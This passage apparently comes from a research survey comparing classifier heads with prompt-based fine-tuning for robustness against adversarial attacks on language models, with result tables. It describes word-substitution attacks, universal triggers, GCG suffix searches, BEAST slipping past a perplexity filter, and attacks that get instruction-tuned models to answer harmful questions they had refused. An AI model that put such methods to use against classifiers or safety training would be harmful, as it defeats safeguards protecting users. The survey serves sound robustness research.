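No published study seems to have measured how far the two methods move the same backbone on the same data. Several have done so for ordinary heads. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) defines as

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad K = XX^{\top},\quad L = YY^{\top}$$

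*X* and *Y* contain one layer's vectors for the same texts before and after fine-tuning. *K* and *L* record how similar each pair of texts is, and HSIC measures how well two such records agree. A CKA of 1 means fine-tuning has left these similarities intact.

Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) applied a related measure to BERT trained to find answers in a passage. The model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), the [CLS] vectors in the later layers of a fine-tuned ALBERT model looked very different from those in any layer of the original. Xu and colleagues also found that the [CLS] vector moved a long way. Without the same measurements at [MASK], these results can't show that templates cause less change.

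The answer could also depend on the measure. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between how well the output layer can recover an answer from a given layer and how much that layer's vectors have changed. A template classifier could score well on the first measure from the start, because its output layer is already trained. CKA on ordinary text would not show whether the response to a trigger had survived fine-tuning. Testing this would require inserting the same trigger before and after fine-tuning and comparing the shifts it causes.

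### Keeping pretrained features on purpose

If pretrained features help against word substitution, preserving them should make a classifier more robust. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, tried this during adversarial training with a classifier head. Their method, RIFT, trains the model both to predict the label and to produce features that can be matched to the pretrained features of the same text. RIFT does this matching only among texts of the same class, because spreading all texts apart would work against separating the classes.

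The table gives accuracy in percent on IMDB film reviews under two word-substitution attacks, Genetic and PWWS. "Weights kept close" means adversarial training with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

| Training | BERT, Genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, Genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial | 74.8 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
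| Adversarial, weights kept close | 73.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| RIFT | 77.2 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 66.3 |

RIFT beat plain adversarial training by 1.8 to 3.2 points, which supports the view that pretrained features are worth keeping. *ROSE* (2022) reports a similar benefit from restricting which parameters fine-tuning updates.

But the table also shows that moving away from the pretrained model can make a classifier more robust. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 37 points, and Dong and colleagues found that the weights moved further from their pretrained values as training put more emphasis on robustness. Keeping the weights close to those values helped slightly against one attack and hurt slightly against the other. So which features the model keeps matters more than how far its weights move.

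### Objections to the small-change account

The evidence for kernel behaviour comes from small training sets, while MVP's advantage persists on full ones. Malladi and colleagues trained for 8,192 steps on AG News with 64 examples per class. One pass through the full dataset takes 15,000 steps with MVP's batches of 8 but only 3,750 with the classifier head's batches of 32, so it isn't clear that MVP moves the weights less. When Malladi and colleagues increased the training data from 64 to 512 examples per class, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning with a template grew on 10 of the 14 tasks, though the average gap rose only from 4.0 to 4.4 points. The theory also covers only the early stage of training with Adam, the usual optimiser for these models.

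The AG News results are also a problem for the account. On this task, the kernel matches fine-tuning equally well with a template and with a head, and template training with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Yet MVP was clearly more robust than the head.

Kernel behaviour also depends on a meaningful template, but MVP was robust without one. Its scores under attack barely fell when random names replaced the label words. Pretraining gives a model no basis for predicting "jack" over "john" after a passage, so the initial error should be about as large as with a random head. On this theory, the backbone should then have to change much more than it does with meaningful label words.

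Feature distortion explains part of Raman and colleagues' results, since a large random layer in the head reduced robustness. But giving a simple head fitted weights instead of random ones improved robustness by less than a point, not the clear gain one would expect from the theory. The theory also concerns natural changes in the data, such as new kinds of animal, rather than an attacker who searches for the worst possible synonym. Good average accuracy on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee protection against such an attacker.

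Xu and colleagues' trigger attack weakened as the number of training examples grew, as one would expect if more training moves the model further from its pretrained state. Their results for null templates conflict with this explanation. With 16 examples per class on SST-2, Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel fell 0.7 points short of fine-tuning with the template "It was [MASK]." and 9.8 points short with a bare [MASK]. Classifiers with null templates therefore seem to move further from the pretrained model and should inherit fewer of its weaknesses. Yet in Xu and colleagues' tests, triggers fooled null-template classifiers about twice as often as those whose templates contained words. The trigger's position right beside [MASK] may outweigh the effect of fine-tuning, in which case distance from the pretrained model is not the main factor in whether a trigger works.

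## Evidence from generative language models

BERT and RoBERTa fill in masked words, but most newer language models generate text by predicting the next word. Raman and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, GPT-2, in both ways and then attacked both versions, and Yang and colleagues did the same with OPT. Training the model to produce a label word made GPT-2 and the two smallest OPT models more robust than adding a classifier head did. The difference almost vanished in OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters or more.

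### A new head or a written label

In a next-word model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first token therefore can't summarise the text as [CLS] does in BERT, so a classifier head takes the last token's vector as input instead. Apart from this difference, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) use the same kind of single-layer head as BERT's in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*.

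The other method places the text in a prompt that ends with "Answer:" and trains the model to write the label. A label can consist of several tokens, ℓ₁ to ℓ_L, so its probability is a product:

$$p(\ell \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p\big(\ell_t \mid \text{prompt}(x),\, \ell_1,\dots,\ell_{t-1}\big)$$

If the model gives "tech" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "nology" 0.9, for example, "technology" gets their product, 0.54. Raman and colleagues moved all their templates to the end of the input for GPT-2, because the model would otherwise have filled the blank before processing the text.

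The two methods are more alike in generative language models than in BERT. Suppose both use the same prompt, every label is a single token, and prompt-based fine-tuning compares only the scores of the label words. Both methods then multiply the same vector by a matrix with one row per class. At the start of training, the only difference is that the classifier head's rows are random, while the label words' rows come from pretraining.

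An attack may also make a model that generates its answer freely output something that isn't a label, which can't happen with a classifier head. Yousefiramandi and Cooney prevent this by restricting the output to the permitted labels.

### Word substitution on GPT-2

Raman and colleagues attacked GPT-2 with TextFooler and TextBugger on two datasets, again averaging results over three training runs. The attack success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures. All numbers are percentages.

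| Dataset, attack | Head, clean → attacked | MVP, clean → attacked | Attack success, head | Attack success, MVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 61.0 → 20.2 | 72.5 → 28.7 | 66.9 | 60.4 |
| BoolQ, TextBugger | 61.0 → 24.9 | 72.5 → 38.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 93.7 → 27.6 | 93.8 → 31.4 | 70.5 | 66.5 |
| AG News, TextBugger | 93.7 → 58.2 | 93.8 → 61.0 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

MVP did better on both metrics in all four tests. On BoolQ, however, it also had higher clean accuracy. The head's 61.0% is about what a classifier would get by always answering "yes", so it had barely learned the task. If TextFooler had overturned the same share of MVP's correct answers as of the head's, MVP would still have scored 24.0% under attack. Higher clean accuracy thus accounts for 3.8 points of MVP's 8.5-point lead under attack, and greater resistance to the attack accounts for the other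 4.7.

AG News gives a clearer comparison because the two methods had almost identical clean accuracy. With GPT-2, MVP led by 3.8 points under TextFooler and 2.8 under TextBugger, less than half its leads of 8.6 and 6.9 points with RoBERTa-base. Its leads with BERT-base were similar to those with RoBERTa-base. Here too, the two methods used different batch sizes, so even the smaller gain on GPT-2 may not come entirely from the templates.

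Plain MVP beat the adversarially trained classifier head in every test with RoBERTa, but only on BoolQ with GPT-2. On AG News under TextFooler, GPT-2 scored 39.6% with the adversarially trained head and 31.4% with plain MVP. MVP with adversarial training still scored highest of the four methods, at 44.0%.

### Size, LoRA and instruction tuning

Yang and colleagues apparently used LoRA for their OPT models without a head, but a separate test suggests that this made little difference. Without LoRA, accuracy under attack was 74.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 77.4% for the 2.7-billion-parameter one, compared with 75.2% and 76.5% with LoRA. The versions with a head scored 76.2% and 77.0%, so the two methods are within two points of each other whether or not the headless models used LoRA. Storing the weights at lower precision, another common way to save memory, also made little difference.

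The type of model mattered much more than the output layer. Yang and colleagues also tested T5, which reads the whole text with one network and writes the answer with another. On IMDB, the attack overturned 64% to 95% of correct answers from T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but only 17% to 23% from OPT models of similar sizes without a classifier head. They conclude that next-word models such as OPT are more robust. But the attack replaced 7% to 14% of the words in T5's inputs and only 3% to 4% in OPT's, so T5 may have been tested on more heavily altered texts.

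Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests across many tasks, seems to have made T5 easier to fool. The attack succeeded more often against the instruction-tuned version at four of five model sizes, and at 3 billion parameters its success rate rose from 64% to 75%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra training included data similar to IMDB and that this helped the attack identify the influential words. If so, familiarity with a task before fine-tuning, which is one of the benefits a template is supposed to provide, does not always protect a model.

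Turbal and colleagues found that an extra stage of training on a related task usually reduced robustness less in larger models. Among models fine-tuned only on the target task, however, the attack success rate did not vary consistently with size. The average across the three bias-detection tasks and two attacks was 44% for the smallest GPT-2, 50% for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and 56% for Gemma 2B. They used LoRA only for the larger models and did not compare classifier heads against written labels.

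### RoBERTa's triggers on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Xu and Wang found LinkPrompt's universal triggers on RoBERTa-large, then tested them on two much larger models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA, using a prompt with the instruction to replace "[mask]" with a label word such as "good" or "bad". Only the training prompt contained worked examples.

They report that the triggers did significantly better than random tokens on Llama 2, but show the success rates only in charts. The type of template made much less difference than it had on BERT and RoBERTa. The scoring method leaves some doubt about whether the triggers changed the model's judgement of the text. An answer counted as correct if the right label appeared among the first five tokens that Llama 2 wrote, so a trigger could count as successful just by making the model start with an irrelevant phrase.

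GPT-3.5 is available only through an online service, so Xu and Wang tested it without fine-tuning. They inserted five-token triggers into the inputs and otherwise used the Llama 2 set-up. The last column of the table is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 23.8% | 70.5% |
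| IMDB | 86.8% | 51.0% | 42.5% |
| Hate speech | 68.6% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| AG News | 68.1% | 62.1% | 25.8% |
| Fake reviews | 58.0% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| Fake news | 54.9% | 64.2% | 19.6% |

The range from 24% to 64% looks alarming, but Xu and Wang give no random-token results for GPT-3.5. Such a baseline matters because random tokens alone had overturned 33% of correct answers on SST in Xu and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa, more than the triggers did on GPT-3.5. (The RoBERTa figure counts a success if any of three random strings works, so it is somewhat inflated.)

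The two detection tasks at the bottom of the table provide the weakest evidence about the triggers, because GPT-3.5 was close to chance on both before the attack. On a two-class task, a classifier that guessed at random each time would change half of its correct answers on a second run even if the text stayed the same. The most convincing result is on IMDB, where GPT-3.5 was accurate before the attack and lost half of its correct answers after it.

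Neither experiment can show whether prompt-based fine-tuning passes on a backbone's weaknesses. The triggers came from RoBERTa, so Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did not inherit the weakness through shared weights. Xu and Wang also didn't train a Llama 2 classifier with a head. To test inheritance, an attacker would have to find triggers on the original Llama 2 and try them on both kinds of classifier built from it. Transfer between models is also unreliable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open chat models.

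### Classifiers with a replaced output layer

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of classification heads on next-word models. They used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that scores vocabulary words with a classification head and fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks included detecting spam, judging IMDB reviews and choosing the more helpful of two conversations.

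Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens after the text. It chooses them with a gradient search like the one used to find universal triggers, but it runs the search on the finished classifier and finds new tokens for every input.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. On IMDB, ten rounds of the GCG attack overturned almost all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest model's. On spam detection, the attack's success rate was higher for a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that asks which of two words is longer. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

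Adversarial training had a clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, so a classifier with a new head can become much more robust without any change to its output layer. But models trained against attacks that add tokens to the end of the text remained vulnerable when the same kind of attack put them at the beginning. Howe and colleagues also found that BEAST, an attack that draws its tokens from a small language model to keep them plausible, got past a perplexity filter on a sample of texts.

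Howe and colleagues also tested one generative task. They asked instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models harmful questions and counted an attack as successful if a model answered a question it had previously refused. On this task, robustness did rise steadily with model size, which they attribute to the models' safety training.

None of the seven tasks allows a direct comparison of the two methods. All six classification tasks use a classifier head, and the refusal task uses only written answers. The refusal models were also trained differently, and another language model judged their answers. A steadier trend on the refusal task is therefore not evidence that writing an answer is safer than using a head.

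The study nearly ran the necessary experiment, because its classifiers already received prompts. The IMDB prompt, for instance, includes an instruction to return "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", but a new, randomly initialized head replaces the layer that could have scored those words. A second set of models that kept the original layer would have shown how much the random head affects robustness when the input text is the same.

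### Current models trained both ways

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 fine-tunes one current open model both ways and attacks both versions. The direct comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, used GPT-2 (released in 2019) and OPT (released in 2022). Like the tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, they are now too old to give much basis for choosing a method for a current model.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned newer models both ways to classify patents, but did not attack the models. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on a private dataset where each patent has one of five labels and a public one where a patent can have several of 14 labels.

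| Model | One label, head | One label, written | Several labels, head | Several labels, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 84.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.4 | 80.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 82.8 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.9 | 82.8 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Mistral, 7B | 82.6 | 85.3 | 77.2 | 81.9 |

Neither method was consistently better. The large gap for the instruction-tuned Llama model arose because training with a classifier head failed to converge. Attacking that pair would repeat the problem with GPT-2 on BoolQ, where one classifier had hardly learned the task. Gemma would be a better choice because the two methods' scores differ by about one point or less on both datasets. But its written-label version had four times as many trainable parameters, so the comparison would need adapters of equal size.

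Computing time may help explain why nobody has published the second half. Raman and colleagues needed about a day on one graphics processor for each attack on a model with fewer than a billion parameters. On the modest processor that Yousefiramandi and Cooney used, Mistral classified 0.74 patents a second with a classifier head and 0.23 when it wrote the label. At those speeds, an attack that makes 200 queries for each of 1,000 texts would take about three days with the head and ten with written labels.
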